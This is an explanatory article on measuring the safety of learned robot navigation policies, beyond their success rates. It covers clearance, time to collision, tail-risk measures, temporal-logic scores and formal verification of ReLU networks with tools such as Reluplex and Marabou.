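# Measuring how safe a learned robot navigation policy is, beyond whether it reaches its goal

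## What does a success rate leave out?

A learned navigation policy is a neural network that steers a robot. At each step, it takes in the robot's sensor readings and returns the robot's next movement. A training program adjusts the network over many thousands of attempts until the robot usually reaches its goal, so nobody writes the steering rules by hand. Researchers judge the policy mainly by its success rate, the share of test runs in which the robot reaches its goal. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots that move among people, lists success rate as a fundamental measure that applies to almost every method in the field.

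Two policies with the same success rate can carry very different risks. One may brush past furniture that the other avoids by half a metre. A policy may also drive well on every test route and still drive into a kind of wall that the tests didn't include.

### A small robot without a map

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) uses the TurtleBot 3, a wheeled research robot less than 20 cm long, wide and high. Its lidar, a laser sensor, measures the distance to the nearest object in seven directions, spaced 30° apart across the half-circle in front of the robot, with a range of one metre. The policy takes these seven distances, plus the distance and angle to the goal, and selects one of three movements: 5 cm forward, or a 30° turn on the spot to the left or right.

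In mapless navigation, the robot has no floor plan, only its current local readings and the relative position of the goal. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses this setup, with separate localisation software supplying the goal's position. This approach is attractive because one policy can work in rooms it wasn't trained in, but it also means the policy may receive almost any combination of readings. In an early example, *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017) trained a policy on ten laser distances in simulation and then used it to drive a real robot through an office. Inputs have grown since then, and the network in *Beyond Specialization* (2026) takes 1,200 lidar rays.

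Reinforcement learning produces such a policy by trial and error. The training program starts from random settings and lets the robot attempt the task, mostly in simulation, because, as Tai and colleagues noted, the attempts could damage a real machine. One attempt is an episode, and it ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits something or runs out of time. After every step the program computes a number called the reward, and it keeps adjusting the network so that movements which led to a high total reward become more likely. Amir and colleagues used this formula:

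reward = 3 × (previous distance to goal − current distance to goal) − 0.001

The team added 1 for reaching the goal and subtracted 1 for a collision. Chance affects training at many points, including the network's starting settings and the robot's exploratory moves. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines these random choices, so the same training method produces a different policy with a new seed. The team ran each of three training algorithms with 52 seeds and saved every run at five stages. This produced 780 policies, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training.

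The TurtleBot's network has nine inputs, two middle layers of sixteen units each, and three outputs. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Units in the middle layers then apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a toy example from Amir and colleagues, inputs of 2 and 3 give 20 and −7 in the middle layer, ReLU turns these into 20 and 0, and a final weighted sum gives 40. The robot's network computes a final sum like this as the score for each of three movements, and the robot carries out the movement with the highest score. Training changes only the weights and constants, of which a network this size has 483.

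This design matters for safety in two ways. When the scores for two actions nearly tie, a very small change in one lidar reading can switch the robot from turning to driving forward. And because each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, the network is a set of linear formulas, each covering one region of inputs, which a program can analyse region by region instead of trying inputs one at a time.

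### Arrivals, collisions and timeouts

A test run usually ends in success, a collision or a timeout. In *DUGM-R*, Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026) compared navigation methods in a simulated hospital and set a threshold for each outcome. A run was a success once the robot came within 0.25 m of its goal, a collision when the gap between the robot's body and an obstacle shrank to about 0.10 m, and a timeout after 200 seconds. Dividing each count by the number of runs gives the success, collision and timeout rates, which here add up to 100%.

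Even this simple split between collisions and timeouts separates methods with similar success rates. Over the same 90 runs, the Dynamic Window Approach, a classical planner with hand-written rules, reached the goal 46 times, and a learned policy labelled DDGM reached it 47 times. The classical planner collided in 14 runs and timed out in 30, while the learned policy collided in all 43 of its failures. That is a large difference in a hospital ward, yet the learned policy's success rate is about one percentage point higher.

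A low collision rate can also be misleading, since a robot that barely moves will rarely hit anything. Another planner in the same comparison, Nav2 MPPI, collided in 3 of the 90 runs but timed out in 55. In one scene of *IndustryNav* (2025), a benchmark for industrial sites, a model had a collision rate of 1.77% and no successes.

Definitions of success also differ. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the robot arrives without a collision or a timeout. Other simulators let the run continue after contact, and the success rate can then be almost unrelated to safety. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports on a robot arm whose tip could reach its goal by passing through a pillar. Success stayed near 100% even when a policy collided in 80% of episodes.

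Published benchmarks also count runs with collisions as successes. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) measured contact in six agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings, and found it in 38.5% to 56.8% of the successful runs. The agent with the highest success rate, 67.5%, also had the largest share of successes with contact. When agents could no longer slide along obstacles after touching them, that agent's success rate fell to 31.4%. The stricter definition of success, arrival without any collision, is therefore the better starting point, though it still leaves a good deal out.

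### Five centimetres and fifty

A robot has to cross a room with a large box between its start and its goal. Policy A turns just enough to miss the box and passes its side with 5 cm to spare, while policy B swings wide and passes with 50 cm. Across a hundred such runs, both policies score 100% success with no collisions. But if the robot mistakenly turns 30° towards the box as it draws level with it, then moves forward in 5 cm steps, each step closes the gap by 2.5 cm. The robot touches the box after two steps under policy A and after twenty under policy B, so policy B leaves many more chances to correct the mistake.

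The two policies differ in clearance, the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle at a given moment. For a round robot and a round obstacle, *OASIS* (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues, 2026) computes clearance as the distance between the two centres minus the two radii. A collision occurs when clearance is zero or less. The paper also defines a milder event, a violation of the safety margin, which occurs when clearance falls below a chosen distance, even without contact. With that distance set at 20 cm, policy A violates the margin on every run and policy B never does.

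Nothing in the TurtleBot's reward favours policy B. Both routes earn the same total for progress towards the goal, because they start and finish at the same distances from it. The reward has no penalty for passing close to the box and subtracts 0.001 for every step, so the shorter route earns slightly more. Training also discounts later rewards, which further favours the shorter route. Some teams correct for this in training. Feng and colleagues, for example, subtract a small penalty whenever clearance drops below 1.2 m. Travel time and path length, which researchers also commonly report, make policy A look better too.

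More distance from obstacles is not always better, though. Amir and colleagues sketch a path that stays so far from an obstacle that the robot never reaches its goal.

### Four kinds of graded measure

Clearance is one of several measures of how close the robot came to harm on the paths it drove. These measures come from actual runs, so they are easy to collect and interpret, but they depend heavily on which routes the testers chose.

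Another measure is the share of possible situations that a policy mishandles, including those the robot has not yet met. One can take every possible sensor reading with an obstacle close ahead and free space to one side, and calculate the fraction on which the policy drives forward. Policy B takes wide detours around boxes, but it might do badly on this measure if a thin pole shows up in only one lidar beam. This kind of failure was common among the TurtleBot policies, with 752 of the 780 breaking at least one rule against driving into an obstacle.

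A success rate also leaves out *tolerance of sensor error*. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) show two policies that both reach the goal without touching anything in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They then let each input be off by a small fixed amount and compute a range that contains every movement each network could then produce. One policy's range runs into obstacles, while the other's stays clear. Neither the success rate nor the clearance on the path actually driven would reveal this difference.

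*Severity of harm* depends on what the robot might hit and how fast it is going. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, compare a robot passing a trash bin with one passing a baby on the same route. Neither robot collides, but the second ought to keep further away and move more slowly. They also point out that clearance doesn't change when a robot doubles its speed on the same path, and speed doesn't change when it passes closer, so they combine the two by dividing speed by distance. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s one metre from an obstacle scores 0.5, and doubling its speed or halving its distance raises the score to 1. Plain contact counts don't measure severity. Pham and colleagues state that their contact flag gives no information about force, speed or damage.

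### Verdicts and scores, tests and proofs

A safety property is a rule of the form "for all inputs in this set, the network must not choose this action". Checking one gives a yes/no result, which suits a minimum standard but is a poor way to compare policies. A policy that breaks the rule on one input in a million fails, and so does a policy that breaks it on half of them, whereas a graded score would rank the first above the second.

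Scores can also distinguish between policies that pass every check. Amir and colleagues checked TurtleBot policies for collisions and endless turning on the spot, and only two of the 780 passed every check. One could drive forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 m ahead, while the other never did so with an obstacle closer than 0.88 m. Which is better depends on the job, since the more cautious policy leaves more room for error but tends to take longer paths and may fail when the goal is close to an obstacle.

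Both verdicts and scores can come from testing or from verification. Testing runs the policy on some inputs and observes what happens, while verification uses mathematical reasoning to cover every input in a stated set. A verifier is a program that either proves a safety property for the whole set or returns a counterexample, an input that breaks it. For example, if the rule is that the output of the toy network above must stay below 7, a verifier can refute it with the inputs 0 and 2, for which the output is 22.

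The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he allowed an exception for programs with a finite set of inputs, where one can try them all. This is impractical for the TurtleBot. Even if its seven lidar readings are rounded to whole centimetres between 20 cm and one metre, each beam has 81 possible values, which gives about 23 trillion combinations before counting the distance and angle to the goal. Ordinary test runs cover a tiny part of these. Even under typical conditions, a hundred runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%.

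Testing can handle larger networks than formal verification can. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* explains that engineers give up formal guarantees and treat the system as a closed box because methods that reason about its inner workings do not extend to the large networks used in practice. To make verification faster, the TurtleBot team cut its network's middle layers from the 64 units used in earlier work to 16. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on checking autonomous systems, teaches both approaches, starting with methods that search for failures by sampling and then moving to formal methods.

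A proof also covers only the rule and the set of inputs it specifies. If the rule concerns a single step, the proof does not show what happens on the next one, and if the set omits a kind of obstacle, the proof does not cover that obstacle. The set may also include sensor readings that no real room would produce, so a valid counterexample can have no practical importance.

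## What can be measured from the paths a robot drives?

Simulators and well-equipped laboratories record a robot's position, its speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle at every step of a run. The measures below are all calculated from this record. They require no access to the network inside the policy, so researchers can apply them to a learned policy, a hand-written planner or a person with a joystick.

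### Minimum clearance

Suppose the record shows distances of 0.9, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.7 m to the nearest obstacle at four moments of a run. The minimum clearance of that run is the smallest of these, 0.45 m. Researchers usually average this number over many runs. *CoCoNav* (2026), which tests planners in crowds, uses this formula:

average minimum distance = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N) / N

Here N is the number of runs, and each D is the smallest distance between the robot and any pedestrian in one run.

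Published distances are comparable only if they are measured between the same points. If the radii of a robot and a person add up to 0.45 m, they are touching when their centres are 0.45 m apart, but have a comfortable gap when their surfaces are 0.45 m apart. *AirPlayground* (2026), a benchmark for learned drone policies, measures from the edge of the drone's body, so a negative value shows how far the drone has intruded.

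A wider clearance matters most when the world differs from the training environment. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* shows this with a simulated robot arm that can't sense two nearby pillars and has to learn their positions in training. With an ordinary collision penalty, the arm's tip passed the pillars with a minimum clearance of 9.6 mm. An extra penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar raised this to 47.9 mm. The pillars were then enlarged from a radius of 3 cm to as much as 5.5 cm. At the largest size, policies with the smaller clearance reached the goal without a collision in fewer than 10% of runs, while those with the larger clearance stayed above 88% at every size. The larger clearance made the path about 19% longer. A robot with a lidar could steer around a thicker pillar, so clearance probably matters less for it than for the arm.

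### Time inside a danger distance

Minimum clearance depends on a single moment. A robot that brushes past one chair gets the same score as one that hugs the furniture all the way. Counting the steps that the robot spends too close to something separates the two:

cost of a step = 1 if the nearest obstacle is closer than the danger distance, otherwise 0

The cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its steps, and dividing that sum by the number of steps gives the share of time in danger. With a danger distance of 0.5 m, the four-moment record above has a cost of 1, so the robot was in danger 25% of the time.

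This 0/1 cost is common in constrained reinforcement learning, where a policy is trained to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost per run below a limit. In the setup used by He and colleagues, the danger distance is 0.5 m, and anything closer than 0.4 m counts as a collision and ends the run. The cost is therefore the same at 0.49 m and 0.41 m. It can also make a policy that crashes quickly look safer than it is, because no more cost is added after the run ends.

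When the researchers compared seven training methods, one called RCPO averaged the fewest danger steps per run (1.17) but collided in 4.0% of runs. Their own method averaged 1.52 danger steps but had the fewest collisions, in 1.7% of runs, and it reached the goal in 98.3% of runs, against 90.0% for RCPO. The number of danger steps varied by about 1.5 for both methods, so a difference of 0.35 is too small to rank them on that measure.

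### Time to collision

Neither clearance nor the danger cost takes account of speed. Time to collision does, by expressing the gap in seconds:

time to collision = clearance / closing speed

Closing speed is the rate at which the gap between the robot and an obstacle shrinks. A robot 0.3 m from a wall would hit it in 3 seconds at a closing speed of 0.1 m/s, and in 0.2 seconds at 1.5 m/s. A policy that selects ten movements a second would have thirty chances to avoid the wall in the first case and two in the second.

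The time-to-collision formula assumes that the robot and the obstacle keep their present speed and direction. If the gap isn't shrinking, the time is infinite, even for a robot driving along a wall 5 cm away, where a small steering error toward the wall would make it finite. The speed-to-distance ratio that Bae and colleagues use avoids this problem because it includes the robot's full speed in any direction. For a robot heading straight at a fixed obstacle, the ratio is one divided by the time to collision. They record both the average and the maximum ratio while the robot is within 1.25 m of the obstacle, because the average alone could hide a brief burst of speed.

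A robot's minimum distance from people and its time to collision can rank policies in opposite orders. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) trained two network designs to cross simulated crowds of 15 people. They combined each design with four versions of the reward, trained every combination with three seeds and tested over 100 episodes. In a scenario where people walk across a circle towards the opposite side, the AttnGraph design with no reward term for people kept an average minimum distance of 0.48 m and an average time to collision of 1.83 seconds. Adding a penalty for approaching people at high speed improved the distance to 0.55 m but worsened the time to 1.69 seconds.

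### One signed score per run

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "always stay beyond 0.4 m" or "reach the goal within a minute". It also gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. *TGPO* (2025), which trains policies on such rules, credits the score to Donzé and Maler (2010).

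*Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes how to calculate the score by starting with simple conditions and combining them. A condition of the form "this quantity is at least this threshold" has a score equal to the quantity minus the threshold. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, because the condition must hold at every moment, and "eventually" takes the largest.

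For "always stay beyond 0.4 m", the formula is:

score = smallest value of (distance − 0.4) over the run

The distances 0.9, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.7 m give differences of 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.3 m, so the run scores 0.05 m, the smallest difference. Had the third distance been 0.35 m, the score would have been −0.05 m. A score of 0.05 m means that any other path that stays less than 5 cm from this one at every moment also satisfies the rule (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022, *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*).

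For a single distance rule, the score is minimum clearance minus a constant. The logic becomes more useful when a task has several parts. Suppose the robot must also come within 0.25 m of its goal, and its distances to the goal at the same four moments are 3, 2, 1 and 0.1 m. "Eventually within 0.25 m" scores 0.15 m, and the two rules together get the smaller of their two scores, 0.05 m. A robot that stops for good after the third moment scores −0.75 m, however far it stays from obstacles. Rules can also include deadlines. Cleaveland and colleagues use a rule that allows an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline to leave the range of distances at which its sonar works, provided it returns within a set time.

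The score depends only on the worst moment, so it can't distinguish a path with one close pass from a path with many. The part of a rule with the smallest number sets the score, so when a rule combines distances with times or speeds, the choice of units affects which part that is.

Recent tools apply the method to learned policies. *SPECOLA* (2026) turns written rules into monitors that score each run in four existing families of robot simulations. *ROVER* (2025) scores many runs against many rules, then combines the results into one safety score for a policy whose inner workings are unknown.

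### The worst tenth of the runs

An average over runs can hide a few very bad ones. Suppose policies C and D are each run 100 times. Policy C spends 2 steps inside the danger distance in every run, while policy D spends 20 in each of ten runs and none in the other 90. Both average 2 steps per run, but something went badly wrong in ten of policy D's runs.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst stated fraction of runs. Over the worst tenth, policy C scores 2 and policy D scores 20. He and colleagues give the general definition:

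CVaR = smallest value, over all numbers u, of u + (average of max(cost − u, 0)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.9, the formula covers the worst tenth. For policy C, the minimum is 2, reached at u = 2, where there is no excess cost. For policy D, the minimum is 20, reached at u = 20. Some papers instead use α for the size of the tail, so readers have to check which convention applies.

A related measure, value at risk, is the cost that a policy doesn't exceed in a stated share of its runs. At 90%, the value at risk is 2 for policy C and 0 for policy D, because exactly 90 of policy D's 100 runs were free of danger. Policy D is therefore safer by this measure, which doesn't reflect how bad its other ten runs were.

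The crowd tests show signs of the same pattern. In a corridor scenario, one policy that Soualhi and colleagues trained had an average minimum distance of 0.71 m, but it spent 4.2% of the time within 0.25 m of someone. Any run with such a close encounter had a minimum distance of 0.25 m or less, so these encounters must have occurred in only some of the runs.

In 2022, researchers first combined these tail measures with robustness scores to compare neural controllers. In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used the risk of a low robustness score to pick the safest of four lane-keeping networks in a driving simulator, under five rules.

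Cleaveland and colleagues applied the approach to a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers through a hallway using 21 lidar beams. They trained six controllers and simulated each one taking a right-hand turn 50,000 times with each of three lidar models. One model returned true distances with slight noise, another had five beams fail in each run, and the third used a neural network to imitate the real car's readings. The car had to keep a minimum distance from the walls, and the team calculated 95% confidence upper bounds on the risk.

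The ranking depended heavily on the lidar model. With near-perfect readings, controller 1 had the lowest CVaR, and its worst tenth of runs kept about 8 cm more than the required distance on average. With the imitated readings, it dropped to fifth, and by the same bound its worst tenth fell about 17 cm short. Controller 6 rose from fifth to first, although its worst tenth also fell short, by about 10 cm.

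The choice of tail measure also mattered. When five beams failed, controller 4 ranked first by value at risk but third by CVaR. With the imitated readings, it ranked fourth by both measures. The team took this as evidence that the extreme tail better predicts how a controller will perform in new conditions. That interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on six controllers and one turn. CVaR can also be used as a training target, as He and colleagues did.

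### What social-navigation benchmarks report

Benchmarks for robots that move among people use most of these measures, along with some based on personal space. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones, and *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) uses them in tests with a real robot. The intimate zone extends to 0.45 m, the personal zone to 1.2 m and the social zone to 3.6 m, and the public zone is everything beyond that. The measure is the share of time the robot spends in each zone around the nearest person.

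Other benchmarks reduce this to one or two thresholds, but the distances vary between benchmarks. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) reports the share of the path on which the robot stays more than 0.5 m from everyone, and it separates collisions with people from collisions with objects. *FLUX* (2026) reports the share of time within 1.2 m and counts approaches closer than 0.45 m. Soualhi and colleagues use 0.25 m and 0.45 m. A robot that passes someone at 0.48 m has therefore intruded under the 0.5 m threshold but not under the 0.45 m one. The benchmarks also use "compliance" differently. A high percentage is good in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation*, but in the tables by Soualhi and colleagues it means the robot spent more time too close to people.

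*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) counts the steps at which a robot enters space that a person is about to occupy, so cutting across someone's path counts even before the two are close. It also averages the robot's distance to people over only these steps. This average can mislead, because a policy with one such step at 0.30 m looks worse than a policy with a hundred at 0.35 m.

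A robot can also keep a safe distance most of the time and still collide with people often. *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception* (2025) reports results from the RoboSense Challenge, a social-navigation contest in which compliance meant staying at least 0.5 m from everyone. The winning entry complied 86.3% of the time but hit a person in 32.4% of episodes. The eleventh-placed entry complied 86.4% of the time and hit a person in 37.0% of episodes. Most steps in a run happen far from anyone, so a short but serious encounter barely changes the compliance percentage.

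### When success and clearance disagree

Soualhi and colleagues' corridor tests are a clear example from learned policies. The four rows below all use the AttnGraph design and differ only in the reward.

| Reward term for people | Success rate | Average minimum distance | Average time to collision | Time within 0.45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0.16 m | 0.79 s | 10.9% |
| Penalty based on distance | 67% | 0.34 m | 1.27 s | 7.9% |
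| Penalty based on approach speed | 59% | 0.35 m | 1.30 s | 6.6% |
| Penalty based on personal space | 74% | 0.67 m | 1.96 s | 5.5% |

In the first three rows, the policies that keep farther from people succeed less often. Choosing among these three by success rate alone would favor the policy that passes people at 16 cm. But success and distance needn't conflict, since the policy trained with the personal-space penalty, in the last row, scored best on every measure in the table.

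The team calculated the distances only from successful runs because failed runs tend to be short and end abruptly, which distorts the statistics. But a policy that succeeds in 59% of runs may have succeeded in the easier ones, where people were already further away. The team suspected this effect in another experiment, in which robots with a narrow or short field of view sometimes kept larger distances while succeeding less often.

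Including failed runs creates the opposite problem, because a policy that crashes early can look more considerate than a competent human driver when judged only by its distance from people. *SONG* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four camera-based policies in 500 simulated episodes with walking people. On the 100 hardest episodes, a policy called NoMaD kept an average minimum distance of 1.13 m from people, while human operators who steered the same robot by its camera kept 0.52 m. NoMaD reached the goal in 3% of these episodes and the operators in 80%. NoMaD failed by hitting fixed obstacles in 96% of episodes, so it probably seldom got far enough to meet anyone.

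A robot can also keep its distance from people by stopping. Trepella and colleagues ran eight hand-written controllers through eight scenarios on a real wheeled robot, five times each, and tracked everyone's position with ten cameras. In one scenario, the robot turns into a narrow passage as a person comes out. The controller with the largest average minimum distance, 0.83 m, failed to reach the goal in four of its five runs because it stopped at the corner just as the person appeared. The plain Dynamic Window Approach had an average minimum distance of only 0.36 m but reached the goal all five times. Five runs are too few for the difference in distance to be statistically significant.

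The team had meant to include learned policies, but most of those they considered performed poorly in the real world. One popular model could issue only one command every two seconds on the robot's computer, while the other controllers issued twenty a second. The best real-world comparison of these measures therefore provides little direct evidence about learned policies.

People's judgements partly support using distance as a measure. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to rate 24 real-robot runs shown as overhead animations. Minimum distance, time in the intimate zone and time to reach the goal matched the ratings best, while path length was of little use. No measure captured smoothness well. However, people watching an animation don't feel a robot approaching, and participants who shared a room with the robot in *RESONATE* often gave high ratings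 to controllers that came quite close.

### Standing still and easy routes

A robot that never leaves an empty starting area has a large clearance, no danger cost and an infinite time to collision. Reporting the success rate next to these numbers shows that the robot didn't reach its goal, and so does checking a temporal-logic rule that includes reaching the goal. Neither makes a comparison fair when two policies finish different runs. Bae and colleagues therefore compare the motion of similar models only on the tasks that all of them complete without a collision. Every model then faces the same obstacles on the same routes, but the comparison leaves out the hardest tasks, on which at least one model failed.

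Test routes can also be too easy. Any policy has excellent clearance in an empty hall. *AirPlayground* addresses this with 180 short flights that start close to an obstacle on a path flown by an expert. The researchers select the obstacle before the flight, so a policy's own mistakes can't affect which obstacle it is tested on. The drone must get half a metre past the obstacle without a collision, so it can't pass the test by hovering in place.

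Harder starting points still cover only the situations someone thought to include, so a policy that would drive into a thin pole can have a perfect record if no test room contains one.

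## How does a verifier check a policy for collisions?

A verifier searches the formulas inside the network for any sensor reading at which the policy would drive into an obstacle. Since it doesn't need to drive the robot, it can find collisions with obstacles that no test room contains, such as a thin pole.

### Turning a rule into a query

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a forbidden output. The verifier has to find an allowed input that produces the forbidden output, or prove that there is none. For the TurtleBot, Amir and colleagues wrote the rule against driving straight into an obstacle like this:

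| Part of the query | Condition |
|---|---|
| Front lidar beam | 0.135 to 0.185 m |
| Each of the other six beams | 0.2 to 1 m |
| Angle to the goal | any |
| Distance to the goal | at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Forbidden output | the score for driving forward is higher than both turning scores |

The distances come from the robot's dimensions. The lidar sits at the centre of the body, so no obstacle can be closer to it than 0.135 m. If the robot drives forward with an obstacle less than 0.185 m ahead, it collides within two steps. The 0.2 m minimum for the other beams leaves the robot room to turn, and the minimum distance to the goal excludes cases where it has almost arrived. In every counterexample, therefore, the robot drives towards an obstacle when it could have turned away.

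Two similar rules cover obstacles slightly to one side. For these, the front beam is clear and the beam 30° left or right of centre gives the close reading, but the robot is too wide to get past.

The verifier searches for an input that makes the policy produce the forbidden output, so "satisfiable" (SAT) means that it has found a counterexample and the policy breaks the rule. "Unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that it has proved there is no counterexample. A verifier can also run out of time and give neither answer.

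### A network small enough to check by hand

Imagine a policy with only two lidar beams, one pointing forward and one to the side, which chooses between driving forward and turning. If f and s are the two distances in metres, its scores are:

forward = ReLU(f + s − 0.6)

turn = ReLU(s − 0.5) + 0.15

The robot must not drive forward when f is between 0.1 and 0.2 and s is between 0.2 and 1. A counterexample to this rule would be an input in these ranges for which forward − turn is greater than zero.

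At f = 0.15 and s = 0.8, the forward score is 0.35 and the turn score is 0.45, so the robot turns, but this checks only one of infinitely many possible inputs.

A quick way to cover them all is to bound each score separately. The forward score can't exceed 0.2 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.6, and the turn score can't fall below 0.15. These bounds allow the forward score to be higher than the turn score, but they don't show that it ever is, because a forward score of 0.6 requires s = 1, while a turn score of 0.15 requires s to be 0.5 or less.

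The verifier can get an exact answer by splitting each ReLU into two cases, an active one where it passes its input through and an inactive one where it outputs zero. Within each combination of cases, both scores are linear formulas, so the largest possible difference between them is easy to find.

| Forward ReLU | Turn ReLU | forward − turn | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | f − 0.25 | −0.05 |
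| Active | Inactive | f + s − 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Inactive | Active | 0.35 − s | −0.15 |
| Inactive | Inactive | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The difference is negative in every row, which proves that this policy obeys the rule for every allowed input. If training had produced a constant of 0.05 instead of 0.15 in the turn score, every value in the last column would be 0.1 higher, making the first two positive. The verifier could then return f = 0.2 and s = 0.8 as a counterexample, where the forward score is 0.4 and the turn score is 0.35.

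Splitting the input range at s = 0.5 replaces the four cases with two easy checks. When s is at most 0.5, the forward score is at most 0.1, which is below the minimum turn score of 0.15, so the simple bounds are enough. When s is at least 0.5, neither ReLU's input can be negative, so only the first row of the table applies.

### Why larger networks are hard

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. The TurtleBot's network has 32 ReLUs, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and a network with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

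Verifiers can skip most combinations in practice, but probably not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A quick method for solving any one of them would solve them all, and nobody has found one.

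The argument starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which was already known to be NP-complete. The puzzle has a number of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such puzzle into a ReLU network. An input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false, 1 − x stands for "not x", and each clause becomes a small formula:

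clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds the results of all n clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the total can equal n. Additional ReLUs restrict the inputs to values close to 0 or 1. An input that meets these conditions exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was quick on every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

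*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs gaps in this proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they hadn't shown that a suitable input could be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of every ReLU, which leaves a linear problem, like one row of the table above, that a computer can solve quickly.

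They also proved that the problem is just as hard in the worst case for networks with one middle layer and one output, so making a network shallower doesn't guarantee quick verification. If the number of ReLUs is fixed, however, the time grows only moderately with the rest of the problem. The TurtleBot's narrow middle layers therefore help, because they contain 32 ReLUs, down from 128 in the earlier design.

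### How verifiers skip most of the cases

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear problems. Reluplex gives every unit in the network a provisional value, even if some values are outside their allowed range or some ReLU outputs don't match their inputs. It then repairs these errors one at a time, although each repair may cause a new error elsewhere. If no errors remain, the values describe a counterexample. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after trying to repair it five times.

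The program also keeps tightening the range of values that each unit can take. If a ReLU's input must be positive, the ReLU is active and the program doesn't need to split it. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. The number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks made up an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Checking one rule took about four and a half days of computing in total for 41 of the networks, and the checks on the other four ran out of time. An annual competition for verifiers still uses the same networks and rules. In 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds per check, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026),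 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

For the TurtleBot, Amir and colleagues used Marabou, which began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how it has changed since. Marabou now adds up all the mismatches between ReLU inputs and outputs and tries to reduce the total to zero, instead of repairing ReLUs one at a time. When it has to split a ReLU, it picks the one that most affects this total, and it tightens the bounds again after every split. When several processors share the work and the query has ten inputs or fewer, Marabou by default splits the input ranges, as with s above. This default applies to a single-step TurtleBot query, which has nine inputs.

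The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, relies more heavily on bounds. It uses a graphics processor to calculate linear upper and lower bounds for every layer, and splits cases where the bounds are too loose to decide. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, compared with 483 parameters in the TurtleBot's network. A two-person team at Stony Brook University built the second-place verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

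Verifiers can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an "unsatisfiable" result can't be checked without a proof. In some modes, Marabou can therefore write out its proof for a separate program to check. The competition's organisers also test verifiers on 100 networks made from 3-SAT puzzles, half with a solution and half without, to catch wrong answers.

Rounding can also make a verifier's result unreliable. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this fell short of a strict guarantee. Even in 2026, Ladner and colleagues warned that whether an input extremely close to a rule's boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the software that runs the network.

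### Linking one step to the next

Each collision rule concerns a single decision, but a robot can also fail by turning on the spot forever. The TurtleBot team wrote three rules to rule out such loops. One covers a right turn followed by a left turn, and the other two cover twelve left turns or twelve right turns in a row, which make a full circle. Each sequence leaves the robot facing the way it started, and because its policy always makes the same choice for the same readings, it will repeat the sequence forever.

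These rules are harder to write because the second decision depends on new lidar readings. If the query didn't relate the new readings to the earlier ones, the verifier could return a counterexample in which a wall vanishes between steps.

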